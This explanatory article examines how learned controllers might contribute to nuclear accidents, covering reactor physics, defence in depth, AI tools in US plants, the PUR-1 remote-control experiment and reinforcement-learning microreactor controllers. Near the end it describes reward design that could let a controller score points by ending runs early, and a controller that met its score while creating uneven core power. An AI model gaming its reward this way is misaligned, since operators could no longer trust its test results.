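# How badly designed or deployed AI control systems could cause nuclear accidents

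## How does a reactor stay under control, and what counts as losing it?

A nuclear reactor produces heat from a steady chain reaction, and coolant carries the heat away. Control equipment makes most of the minute-to-minute adjustments, moving neutron-absorbing rods, opening and closing valves and changing pump speeds to keep power, pressure and temperature near the values operators have set. Most of this equipment follows rules that engineers wrote. Researchers and vendors are now also developing learned systems, software whose behaviour comes from training on data or in a simulator, and some of these would take over part of the control task.

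A trained controller might withdraw a control rod when it should insert it, or close a valve that is supplying cooling water. Several defenses can keep such an error from releasing radioactive material, or limit the harm if it does: the physics of the core, which in most designs resists a rise in power; a separate protection system that shuts the reactor down; solid barriers around the fuel; and emergency measures outside the plant. Each works better under some conditions than others, so the damage a bad controller could do depends on those conditions.

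Misuse here means poor design or deployment, not sabotage. Examples include training a controller on an inaccurate simulator or installing it at a plant whose pumps behave differently from those it was trained on. No known nuclear accident began with a learned controller, so the case for concern rests on reactor physics, simulation and accidents with older kinds of automation. This evidence is weaker than a record of accidents involving learned controllers would be.

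### The chain reaction

Most power reactors run on uranium-235. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei, called fission products, and releases heat and two or three neutrons. Some of those neutrons leak out of the core, and others are absorbed by steel, water or the heavier isotope uranium-238 without causing another fission. If on average exactly one neutron from each fission causes another fission, power stays constant and the reactor is critical, which is its normal operating state.

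Physicists write *k* for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Reactivity, written ρ, expresses how far *k* lies from one:

ρ = (*k* − 1) / *k*

Power rises while the reactivity, ρ, is positive and falls while it is negative. Withdrawing a control rod adds reactivity because the rod no longer absorbs neutrons in that part of the core. Diluting the boron that many pressurised water reactors carry in their coolant has the same effect, because boron also absorbs neutrons. To raise power, a controller adds a little reactivity, lets power climb, and then returns reactivity to zero.

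Reactors are controllable because a small share of the neutrons comes late. About 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission emerge from fission products that must first undergo radioactive decay, which takes from a fraction of a second to a minute or more. If every neutron appeared at the instant of fission, no rod mechanism could act quickly enough to control the reaction. In a water-cooled core a neutron lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second or less before something absorbs it, so an excess of one part in a thousand would multiply the power by thousands within a second. As long as the chain reaction depends on the delayed neutrons to keep going, their delay limits how fast it can grow. The same excess then raises the power over something like a minute, which is slow enough for motors, relays and people to respond.

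The slow regime ends when ρ reaches the delayed fraction (about 0.0065 for fresh uranium fuel). The immediate neutrons then sustain the reaction by themselves, the reactor is prompt critical, and power can multiply within thousandths of a second. A scram, the rapid shutdown in which the protection system drops or drives the control rods into the core, takes a second or more, so only a physical change in the core itself can stop the rise in time. The threshold also falls as fuel ages, because plutonium builds up and yields a smaller share of delayed neutrons. The important quantities in judging a controller are therefore how much reactivity it can add and how quickly. Designers limit both through the strength of each rod and the speed of its drive.

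### Feedback from heat, steam and xenon

In most power reactors, the core itself counteracts a rise in power, because heat lowers its reactivity. As the fuel gets hotter, its uranium-238 captures more neutrons without splitting. This happens almost at once, since the heat arises in the fuel. Water adds a slower effect. In these reactors it serves as both coolant and moderator, the material that slows neutrons to speeds at which they readily split uranium-235. Hot water is less dense than cold water and slows fewer neutrons, and steam bubbles, which engineers call voids, slow fewer still, so reactivity drops further.

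*General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, the part of the US federal regulations that sets minimum requirements for water-cooled plants, makes this a design rule. Under Criterion 11, the net effect of the immediate feedback must tend to compensate for a rapid increase in reactivity. The criterion applies in the power operating range, so it doesn't cover a reactor that is just starting up. It also doesn't specify how hot the fuel may get before the rise stops.

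Changes in the water can also raise a reactor's power. In a pressurised water reactor, a valve error that sends too much cold water through the steam generators cools the core, which makes the water in it denser and adds reactivity even though no control rod has moved. In the Soviet RBMK design, the type used at Chernobyl, graphite slows the neutrons and the water mainly absorbs them. Boiling leaves less water to absorb neutrons, which raises the power under some operating conditions.

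Xenon complicates control over several hours. The isotope xenon-135 absorbs neutrons strongly, and most of it comes from the decay of another fission product, iodine-135. At steady power, the core produces xenon about as fast as neutrons and radioactive decay remove it. When power falls, fewer neutrons remain to destroy the xenon, while the iodine already in the fuel keeps decaying into more. After a shutdown from full power, the amount of xenon peaks at roughly ten hours and then falls over the next day or two. Operators who need to hold power during the build-up have to withdraw control rods to compensate. If power then rises, the neutrons destroy xenon faster, which adds reactivity and raises power further.

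The right rod position at noon therefore depends partly on what the plant was doing the previous evening, and a controller that receives only present readings lacks some of the information it needs. In a large core, xenon can also collect at one end while it burns off at the other, and the power then swings slowly between the two ends while total output looks steady. Criterion 12 of the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* requires a design that either makes damaging swings impossible or allows operators and equipment to detect and suppress them reliably.

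### Heat after shutdown

A scram stops the chain reaction, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat falls from about 6.5 per cent of full power immediately after shutdown to about 1.5 per cent after an hour and about half a per cent after a day. The exact values depend on how long the reactor had been running.

In a large plant, those percentages amount to a lot of heat. A reactor that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it still gives off nearly 200 megawatts at the moment of shutdown, 45 megawatts an hour later and 15 megawatts the next day. Fifteen megawatts will boil away more than twenty tonnes of water an hour. No controller can turn this heat off, so pumps, valves, water and usually electricity have to remain available for days. Shutting down solves most of a reactivity problem, such as one caused by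 a fault in the rods, but a reactor with faulty cooling equipment still has to be cooled afterwards.

### Three outcomes and four barriers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that issues nuclear safety standards, says that in every condition a plant must control reactivity, remove heat from the reactor and the fuel store, and confine radioactive material (*Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants*, 2024). Losing control can mean the failure of any of these three functions.

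An uncontrolled chain reaction is an unintended rise in fission that the control system is failing to contain. It may stay well short of prompt critical, and feedback or a scram may end it before the fuel is damaged. Fuel melting follows when the core produces heat faster than it loses it. Above about 1,200 degrees Celsius, the zirconium alloy that encloses the fuel reacts quickly with steam, producing hydrogen and more heat. The uranium dioxide fuel itself melts at around 2,800 degrees. A release occurs when radioactive material gets past the last barrier into the environment.

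These outcomes can occur separately or in a different order. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the chain reaction stopped early in the accident, but decay heat melted a large part of the core. The containment building held back most of the radioactive material. At Chernobyl in 1986, a reactivity accident destroyed the core and caused a very large release. At a factory that makes or reprocesses nuclear fuel, too much uranium solution in a tank of the wrong shape can start a chain reaction with no reactor present. Such an accident can give nearby workers a fatal dose of radiation but release little beyond the site.

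Four barriers normally confine the fission products in a water-cooled reactor. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) lists them as the fuel matrix, the cladding, the boundary of the coolant system and the containment. The fuel matrix is the ceramic pellet in which fission takes place, and it retains most of the fission products as long as it stays solid. The cladding is the sealed metal tubing that holds the pellets. The coolant boundary is the steel reactor vessel and its piping, and the containment is the strong, nearly leak-tight structure around all of it. Other reactor types may have different barriers.

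The number of barriers also changes with the state of the plant. During refuelling, workers open the reactor vessel, and sometimes the containment, while the fuel is still producing decay heat. For this reason, the 1996 IAEA report singles out shutdown as a condition that needs special attention. Trying out new software during an outage therefore carries risk.

### Why protection is separate from control

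A control system keeps the plant at its intended operating point. A separate protection system scrams the reactor and starts emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a limit. *Item A-47*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) summary of a review it closed in 1989, states that control systems hold pressure and temperature within prescribed limits during start-up, power operation and shutdown. It also states that nobody relies on them to perform a safety function in an accident, but that a fault in one can still start an accident.

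Independence between the control and protection systems matters because a shared fault can both cause a disturbance and disable the defence against it. For example, if both systems take the coolant temperature from one sensor and that sensor sticks at a low value, the control system raises power. The protection system receives the same false reading and does nothing.

Several of the US criteria address this. Criterion 21 requires that no single failure disable the protection function. Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or becomes disconnected. Criterion 24 covers the sensor example. It allows control and protection systems to share parts, but if a shared part fails, what remains must still meet every requirement for a protection system. Criterion 25 comes closest to the case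 of the badly trained controller. It requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its design limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as accidental withdrawal of control rods.

Designers have assumed from the beginning that control rods might move wrongly, whatever the cause. The protection system works the same way whether a relay, an operator or a neural network gave the command. This is the best reason to think that a fault in a learned controller in a conventional power reactor would usually end in an unwanted shutdown and lost revenue.

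However, "any single malfunction" covers less than it seems to. A failed relay moves one group of rods, but software that commands rods, valves and pumps together can get several of them wrong in the same minute, in a combination that nobody analysed. In the NRC review, which covered conventional controls, staff looked for control failures that could cause overpressure, overcooling, overheating, overfilling or reactivity events, either singly or in selected combinations. They concluded that most plants already had substantial protection, but found enough gaps to recommend systems to prevent overfilling of the reactor vessel or the steam generators, systems to keep steam generators from drying out, and periodic checks that all of these worked. Conventional controllers could therefore cause problems that some plants' safety equipment did not fully cover, and it took a dedicated review to discover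 this.

Another weakness is common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent components fail for one shared reason. If a wire breaks in one of four identical protection channels, the other three still work, but a mistake in a program that all four run can disable them all. Criterion 22 calls for functional diversity, and for diversity in component design and principles of operation, to the extent practical. But the introduction to the same criteria lists systematic, simultaneous failures of redundant parts among the matters for which the rules are still incomplete. Some plants add a diverse actuation system, a second, differently built means of triggering safety equipment. According to an IAEA publication on such systems, design criteria vary between countries and there is no consensus yet on how much diversity is enough.

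NRC guidance for research reactors and other non-power facilities is based on the principle that most of them can pose acceptably small risk without isolating the protection system from other subsystems, though some, such as high-power test reactors, may need that isolation. This is reasonable for small cores with little decay heat, but it means that any argument that relies on the protection system being separate has to be checked for each facility.

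### Defence in depth

Barriers and protection systems are part of a wider scheme called defence in depth, which uses successive independent layers of protection, each meant to work if the one before it fails. The IAEA divides defence in depth into five levels.

| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Design margins wide enough to absorb ordinary disturbances |
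| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | An automatic limiter that reduces power before it reaches the scram limit |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers assumed | Emergency cooling of the core after a coolant pipe breaks |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Venting the containment through filters to relieve its pressure |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a significant release | Sheltering, evacuation and restrictions on food |

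These levels would act in turn against an unwanted rod withdrawal. Conservative design restricts what the rod can do. A limiter may block the movement or reduce power. If neither is enough, the protection system scrams the reactor. The 1996 IAEA report lists control rod withdrawal among the typical accidents that designers postulate for Level 3, along with slow dilution of boron and breaks in large pipes. Levels 4 and 5 are needed only if shutdown or the cooling that must follow it also fails.

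The boundaries between levels are less clear than in the table. The 1996 report includes the protection system in Level 2, along with the control and limiting systems, but also describes it as starting the emergency equipment in Level 3. The 2024 IAEA report places normal monitoring and control in Level 1. According to the same report, some countries assign accidents with multiple failures but no core melting to Level 3, and others assign them to Level 4. By either report's definitions, a learned controller that moves control rods during normal operation works at Level 1 or 2. If Level 1 fails, the result is an initiating event, a disturbance that would lead to an accident if the safety systems did not respond.

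The layers' combined protection depends on how independent they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that a controller makes an error requiring a scram once in ten years, and that the protection system fails on one demand in 100,000. If the failures are unrelated, both occur together about once in a million years. But if one controller error in a thousand has a cause that also disables protection, such as a corrupted measurement that both systems use, the combined failure happens about once in ten thousand years. That is a hundred times as often, although each system on its own looks as reliable as before. The IAEA requires independence only "to the extent reasonably practicable", so such links can remain.

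In 1996, IAEA advisers rejected the general form of the argument that a mediocre controller is tolerable because the protection system will catch its mistakes. They held that having several layers does not justify continued operation when one is missing, and that accident management may not be used to excuse design deficiencies at earlier levels. Every unnecessary scram also relies on equipment that has some chance, however small, of failing. The IAEA's 2016 design standard, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, accordingly gives the first level its own purpose, to prevent deviations from normal operation, and calls for proven engineering practices to achieve it. It is an open question whether a controller trained by trial and error can count as proven practice.

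According to the 1996 report, most initiating events develop fairly slowly into severe conditions, which gives staff time to diagnose the plant and restore lost functions. Loss of cooling after shutdown is often this slow. A fast reactivity accident happens too quickly for staff to respond this way, so control depends almost entirely on the reactor's physics and automatic systems.

A later report by the IAEA advisory group treats defence in depth as a principle for every type of nuclear installation, including fuel factories and storage facilities, though the layers there protect different equipment against different accidents.

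### Fixed rules and learned systems

A conventional controller applies a feedback rule that someone can write on one line. The most common is the proportional-integral-derivative rule, or PID:

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d (d*e*/d*t*)

Here *e* is the error, for instance the difference between the desired and measured water levels in a tank, and *u* is the command to the valve. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants and, if the tank is reasonably well understood, can calculate whether the level will settle or oscillate.

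In a learned controller, a trained function replaces that line. The function is often a neural network, which turns measurements into a command using thousands or millions of numbers set by training rather than chosen individually. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to increase a numerical reward, such as points for staying close to the target power. The engineer writes the reward and builds the simulator, and the resulting control rule is whatever scored well in training.

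A control system can be automatic without being able to learn. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC), distinguishes artificial intelligence from automation and autonomy. It defines artificial intelligence as technologies that can learn from data or experience to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. Automation follows prescribed rules to perform a specific task. The paper's example is the reactor protection system, which has worked for decades without human help and without learning. Autonomy is the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A learned model may stay fixed after training or keep changing as new data arrive. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) points out that a fixed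 model can give the same output whenever it receives the same input. To that extent, engineers can test it like other software. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are harder to test this way.

Bye, a researcher at the Halden project in Norway, describes a learned controller that regulated the level of a tank in the chemical industry where a PID controller could not. Before accepting a learned controller in a nuclear plant, he would want its inputs and outputs limited so that people could test it for its intended use. Back-up safety systems would deal with the consequences if it still failed. He does not think the field is ready to put learned methods into the safety systems themselves.

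A learned system can have three broad degrees of authority, which determine how directly it can affect the plant. An advising system gives a diagnosis, forecast or recommendation, and a person decides what to do. A system that sets targets sends a desired power or temperature to conventional controllers, which move the equipment within their own fixed limits. A system that moves equipment sends commands straight to rods, valves or pumps. The same trained network could fill any of these roles, but the hazard would differ a good deal between them.

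CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC plot an AI system's authority against the significance of its failure, because the hazard depends on both. Advice about the design or maintenance of a safety system can matter a great deal even if a person reviews every line, because an error the reviewer misses remains in the plant. The regulators also warn that using the same AI system at several reactor sites could lead to common-cause failure. At the other end of the authority scale, they place uses such as learned control and protection algorithms, whose outputs people may be able to check in principle, but not before the equipment acts on them. Either the learned system has to work properly or a more robust safeguard has to contain its failure. For a rod controller in a conventional power reactor, that safeguard is the separate protection system. If the learned software is part of the protection system, the designers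 have to provide another safeguard outside it.

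## Where is learned software used in nuclear facilities today?

In late 2026, the most widespread learned systems in American nuclear plants work with documents. They help staff find procedures and old fault reports, and engineers use similar tools to draft licence applications. Learned systems that directly control equipment are much rarer. In July 2026 a learned controller adjusted an auxiliary rod in a university reactor in Indiana, while the reactor's own safety system remained in overall control. Some developers and officials want power reactors that run with few or no people on site, but those projects are at an earlier stage.

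### Assistants for plant staff

Nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI tools in 2026, and most did, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The main attraction is help with paperwork. Plants record how they respond to any potential problem, from a cracked pavement to an equipment fault, and staff later have to find those records. In The Markup (2025), an executive at the Diablo Canyon plant in California estimated that people there spent about 15,000 hours a year on such searches.

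One of these tools is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026. It consists of two assistants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and the Operating Experience Assistant covers reports of past events and faults. Plants that belong to the industry groups behind the project can use both. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios that the aim was to help workers do more, not to replace them (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026). A six-month pilot preceded the launch, and its early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors and generates about a third of US nuclear power, according to Nuclear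 Engineering International.

A second company, Nuclearn, claims more than 65 US partners for its own search and paperwork tools. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported in August that one of them, the small-reactor developer NuScale, hopes to cut the time its engineers spend looking for information by up to 80 per cent. These companies' figures are about sales and speed, and don't show how often the tools' answers are wrong or how often readers notice.

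Other tools sort reports as well as find them. Plants log defects in condition reports, which cover anything from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe, and experienced staff spend tens of hours reviewing them. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* describes MIRACLE, a tool built to help with the sorting by Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the US government's main nuclear research laboratory. Such a tool only advises staff, but if it gives a leak the same low priority as a broken chair, the repair may be delayed.

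The NIVA and Nuclearn models give their output to people and are kept well away from plant operations, according to the IEEE Spectrum report. In 2025, Lauderdale said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant at that time. Both statements are about connecting AI to equipment, but the text these models produce can still affect operations, because a technician who asks which procedure applies to a valve may follow the answer. Robert Austin of EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, listed decision support and safety compliance among the NIVA pilot's objectives (Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*). He also labelled every screenshot in his slides as unverified output.

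The industry's staff shortage makes this harder to manage. *With a Workforce Crisis on the Horizon* (2026), an account by the investor SJF Ventures, reports that experienced employees are retiring and that speakers at a January 2026 industry conference named workload as the main reason others leave. A tool that saves search time would help, but the retiring employees are also the people best able to spot a wrong answer.

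Diagnostic systems are more directly connected to the machinery because they use live measurements. Argonne National Laboratory tested one at a facility where engineers try out components for sodium-cooled reactors. The system identified a faulty sensor and explained the fault to the operators, who could also question a language model about the readings. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports the engineers' claim that this showed the system can be trusted in complex plants. One sensor fault in a test loop with no chain reaction is weak evidence for that claim. A harder test would include several faults at once, or a serious fault that looks harmless.

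### Design work and licence applications

Learned systems can also affect a reactor before it starts operating. TerraPower, which is building its Natrium reactor in Wyoming, uses AI to check plans and designs and to help with permit paperwork, its founder Bill Gates said in October 2026. INL staff use AI to draft safety and regulatory documents. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist there, told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that the tools may get an expert "between 70 and 90% of the way there", and that the expert remains responsible for the result. The expert still has to check the whole draft, because nothing in it marks which parts need more work.

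A project at the University of Wyoming and INL will use a language model for a narrower task. The researchers want to predict how heat moves through nuclear fuel, which determines how hot a pellet gets at a given power. The model will link existing physics programs, pass data between them and catch common errors. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads the project, says it won't invent new physics or methods. This limits the kinds of mistakes it can make, but if it passed on a value in the wrong units, the result could still be wrong even though every program ran correctly.

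In a trial with two national laboratories, Microsoft, the start-up Everstar and the NRC, the US Department of Energy used an AI tool called Gordian to convert a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day. People usually need four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Gordian also flagged information that the application would need but the safety analysis lacked. A specialist then checked the text and found that it met professional standards, as Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient* reports.

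The time saved is probably less than the comparison suggests, since the specialist's review came after the one-day draft. Engineers had also already done the safety analysis, and the software only converted it into the form that a commercial licence requires. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence about whether AI could produce a sound analysis itself. Guerra and Khlaaf, critics of AI-based licensing, add that AI companies now invest in the nuclear firms that are meant to power their data centres, which may create conflicts of interest.

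### The PUR-1 experiment

PUR-1, at Purdue University in Indiana, is a small reactor for teaching and research. Its sixteen fuel elements sit in a pool of water about five metres deep, and natural circulation cools them without pumps. It was the first US reactor licensed for fully digital instruments and controls, which make it easy for researchers to collect live data.

Purdue's engineers have used those data to build a digital twin, a computer model of the reactor that updates from live measurements and can send commands back. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team kept those commands away from the reactor's own controls. Measurements leave the control system through a one-way link. Commands go only to a separate test rig in the pool, which has its own controller and a motor that moves an auxiliary rod. The rod carries indium foils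 in a sealed plastic container. As it moves, it displaces some of the water that slows neutrons, which slightly changes the reactivity, and the reactor's neutron detectors register the effect.

To find out how strongly the rod acts, the Purdue team moved it in small steps while an operator compensated for each change. They then calculated the reactivity from the speed at which the neutron count rose or fell, using a standard relation:

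ρ = *l* / *T* + Σ βᵢ / (1 + λᵢ*T*)

*T* is the reactor period, the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7, and *l* is the average lifetime of a neutron. The sum covers six groups of delayed neutrons. For each group, β is the group's share of all neutrons and λ is the decay rate of the fission products that emit them. With the values that Theos and colleagues calculate for PUR-1, a period of 100 seconds corresponds to a reactivity of about 0.0006. This reactor would become prompt critical at a reactivity of 0.0075, the total delayed fraction, which is roughly twelve times as high.

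In July 2026, researchers from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the University of Illinois and Purdue used the auxiliary rod to control PUR-1's power from Idaho. INL's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes two stages. The first used a digital control loop, in which software repeatedly corrects any difference between measured and target power. Such a loop doesn't require machine learning. In the second, the team added a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The researchers smoothed out small fluctuations and held the power steady without anyone at Purdue moving a rod by hand.

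The set-up provided a real-time link between INL's supercomputers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. Sending data over these distances causes delays, and a controller that acts on old measurements can push power the wrong way. PUR-1 updates its readings about once a second. In separate tests at Purdue, Theos and colleagues found that encrypting and transmitting the data took about 390 milliseconds, which left about 610 milliseconds for everything else. Their calculations fitted into that time, except that drawing a three-dimensional map of the neutrons sometimes took too long. They also built an estimator that uses a physics model to predict the reactor's state when the connection drops, until new measurements arrive.

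PUR-1's own safety system kept full control throughout the July test. Chris Ritter, director of INL's computing and AI division, said in Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) that the reactor's safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment". The test therefore kept control separate from protection, as conventional plants do.

### How far the result carries

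The experiment shows that a learned system can take part in controlling a real chain reaction over a long-distance link, but it is much weaker evidence that a learned controller could run a power reactor. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, describes the adjustment as the first of its kind in the United States, though another country may have done something similar earlier.

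Holding power steady is the easiest part of controlling a reactor. Start-up, large changes in power and equipment faults all take a reactor further from its usual condition, and the July test involved only small fluctuations. A low-power core also produces too little xenon to cause the delayed effects that complicate control of a large one. It produces little heat as well. In an earlier experiment at PUR-1, water near the surface of the pool warmed by only about one degree while the reactor ran for five hours. A power reactor needs pumps, valves and steam equipment to remove its heat, and its controller would have to coordinate them with the control rods.

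INL describes PUR-1 as low-power but gives neither its power during the run nor the total reactivity worth of the auxiliary rod. Theos and colleagues plot the worth against the rod's position and describe the changes as small. Without the total worth, nobody can calculate from these accounts how much a mistaken command could have raised the power if the safety system had not responded. INL also gives no figures for how closely the learned stage held its target or how it compared with the conventional loop before it. That comparison would be especially useful, because a plant owner has little reason to accept a controller that is harder to analyse unless it performs better.

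The twin's accuracy also matters. In a separate demonstration, in which the twin only supported the operators' decisions, Theos and colleagues took PUR-1 through two cycles of power changes, up to 65 per cent and back to zero. The twin's power predictions differed from the measurements by 9.2 per cent on average. The researchers attribute most of the difference to possible errors in the measured strength of the control rods and to errors that passed from one model to the next.

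The twin includes a surrogate model, a neural network that replaces a slow calculation of where neutrons are in the core. The original calculation took about two hours per case, or 18 minutes after the team tuned it, and they ran it about 2,500 times to train the network. The network's neutron map differed from the calculated one by 3.6 per cent on average, but by up to 70 per cent in places, mostly near the control rods, the neutron source and the edges. Theos and colleagues point out that few neutrons reach those places, so small absolute differences become large percentage differences. The average error was about 18 per cent when compared with gold-foil measurements at the edge of the core.

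These errors do not necessarily prevent the controller from holding power steady, because it measures the actual power at every step and can correct for them. A controller that planned a long manoeuvre would depend more on the model's forecast. The twin can already compare sequences of rod movements that reach the same target, for example to use less fuel or lengthen the time between refuellings. If operators of a larger reactor came to rely on its recommendations, an error in the model could affect which sequence they chose.

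The ultrasonic sensor that measures the auxiliary rod's position picked up reflections from nearby objects and occasionally gave wildly wrong readings, so the team moved the sensor and filtered its signal.

The foreign digital twins in Theos and colleagues' survey have more modest uses. The French reactor builder Framatome works with the utility EDF on simulators for training operators, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University has a twin for monitoring a reactor and identifying its state. Neither use requires software to move equipment.

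### Plans for remote and unattended reactors

Interest in remote control is strongest for microreactors, very small reactors that could supply places such as mines, military bases and isolated towns. This is largely because of staffing costs. Keeping one person at a post day and night takes four or five employees, because a week has 168 hours. Staffing that post costs 200 times as much per unit of electricity at a five-megawatt reactor as at a 1,000-megawatt plant. Developers can reduce this cost by supervising several reactors from one control centre or by designing reactors that need no continuous supervision. Theos and colleagues report that researchers at INL have proposed a digital twin called MAGNET to evaluate remote monitoring and unsupervised operation of microreactors.

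Remote operation doesn't by itself require learned software, and the first stage of the PUR-1 experiment worked without it. Learned control becomes more attractive if the reactor has to follow changing demand or deal with faults that its designers did not program it to handle. An on-site crew would also be most useful in those situations. A small core produces less decay heat, so it may allow more time to respond, but if the site is unstaffed, someone has to travel there to make repairs that the software can't.

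INL is planning a more ambitious test. In February 2026 it announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia on PROMETHEUS, which POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) describes as a demonstration of an autonomous, AI-driven reactor. The wider effort also aims to halve the time it takes to deploy new reactors. PUR-1 offers only limited preparation for the autonomous reactor demonstration, since its learned controller moved one auxiliary rod while a separate safety system supervised it.

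At an IAEA symposium in December, a US Department of Energy scientist presented a vision in which nuclear energy powers AI and AI shapes nuclear energy. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that the Trump administration's top nuclear scientists think AI can replace people in power plants. Even if a plant needed very few people during months of steady operation, it might still need several trained people within minutes of a pump failure.

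## Why can a learned controller pass its tests and fail in the plant?

Engineers train learned controllers in simulators, and do most of the testing there too, because nobody lets an untrained controller practise on a working power reactor. A good test result therefore shows that the controller scores well in that simulator, in conditions similar to those it trained in. The controller can still fail in a plant if the score omits something important, if the simulator is inaccurate, or if the plant changes over time.

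### Training a controller

In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a simulated Holos-Quad, a helium-cooled microreactor design that would produce 22 megawatts of heat. Its core has eight control drums, which are rotating cylinders with a neutron absorber on one side. Turning the absorbers away from the core adds reactivity, and turning them towards it removes reactivity. The controller has to turn the drums so that the reactor's power follows a changing demand.

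To set up the problem for reinforcement learning, the researchers had to define a state, an action and a reward. The state is the information the controller receives every second: the present power, the power one second earlier, the target for the next second and the drum angles. The action is a drum speed of up to half a degree per second. The reward for each second is

*r* = 2 − |*p* − *d*|

where *p* is the measured power and *d* the demanded power, both as percentages of full power. A controller that is 1.5 per cent off target earns half a point.

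Even a one-line reward can encourage the wrong behaviour, which is why this one includes the constant 2. The simulator ends a training run early if power strays more than 5 per cent from the target or the drums reach the end of their travel. Without the constant, a controller could never earn more than zero in any second, and it could lose fewer points by ending the run quickly than by staying in operation.

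The simulator calculates how power responds to the drums. Tunkle and colleagues used a point kinetics model, which treats the core as a single point with one power level. The model includes delayed neutrons, the temperatures of the fuel, moderator and coolant, and the build-up of xenon. It can't represent differences in power between parts of the core, but it runs fast enough for training that takes more than a million steps.

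The network starts with random numbers, so its first commands are useless. It receives a state and returns a drum speed with some random variation, and the simulator calculates the next state and the reward. After many such steps, the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward than expected more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment to keep training stable, and then the cycle repeats. Training produced the best version of the simplest controller after about 1.2 million steps, or two weeks of simulated operation. All of those steps used one 200-second pattern of demand, which fell from 100 to 55 per cent of full power and rose again to 80.

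### The case for learned control

Tunkle and colleagues compared the learned controllers with a PID controller tuned on the same pattern, then tested them all on three new patterns: one with steeper changes, one that went down to 30 per cent power, and one that lasted about five and a half hours. The errors below are averages, as percentages of full power. Drum movement, the study's measure of control effort, is from the steeper test.

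| Controller | Error, steeper test | Drum movement | Error, low-power test | Error, long test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.37 | 92° | 0.60 | 0.0064 |
| Learned, one command for all drums | 0.15 | 92° | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Learned, one network commanding eight drums separately | 0.13 | 228° | 0.21 | 2.22 |
| Learned, copies of one network, each turning one drum | 0.39 | 95° | 0.46 | 0.19 |

The learned controller cut the error by more than half in both short tests when all drums received the same command. The low-power result is especially encouraging because power never went below 55 per cent in training. Learned controllers can evidently work in some conditions that were absent from their training.

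Some of this advantage may come from better information. The learned controller received the drum angle, which affects how much reactivity each degree of rotation adds, and the PID controller did not. Engineers could also give a conventional controller the angle and let its constants vary with it. Tunkle and colleagues treat PID as a reference point and expect a controller that plans ahead with a model of the reactor to beat it, although such planning may be too slow with a detailed model of the core.

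The researchers also added random noise to the power readings, with a standard deviation of up to 5 per cent of full power, and ran each noise level 50 times. As the noise increased, two of the learned controllers (the one with a single command and the one with a copy of the network for each drum) followed the target more accurately than PID and moved the drums less, which should reduce wear on the motors and bearings. But without noise, these controllers moved the drums about as much as PID did, so any reduction in wear depends on how noisy the readings are.

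The noise test probably put the PID controller at a disadvantage. Tuning on clean signals had given the second-to-second change in error nearly four times the weight of the error itself, and noise disturbs that change the most. An engineer who expected noisy readings would filter them or reduce that weight. The researchers acknowledge that practical controllers usually work with filtered data.

### What the reward leaves out

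The network that commanded the eight drums separately had the lowest error in both short tests. In the steeper test, it scored about 374 out of a possible 400 on the reward formula, against 370 for the learned controller with a single command and 326 for PID. But it moved the drums about two and a half times as much as either of the others, because it turned some inwards while turning others outwards.

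In a point model, the effects of drums turning in opposite directions cancel. In a real core, power would rise near the drums that had turned outwards and fall near the others, so some of the fuel could run too hot while total power stayed on target. The reward had no term for this uneven power, and the simulator could not have calculated one. In the long test, the controller's average error rose to 2.22 per cent. When the researchers also disabled one drum, many of the others soon reached the ends of their travel, leaving few to control the reactor.

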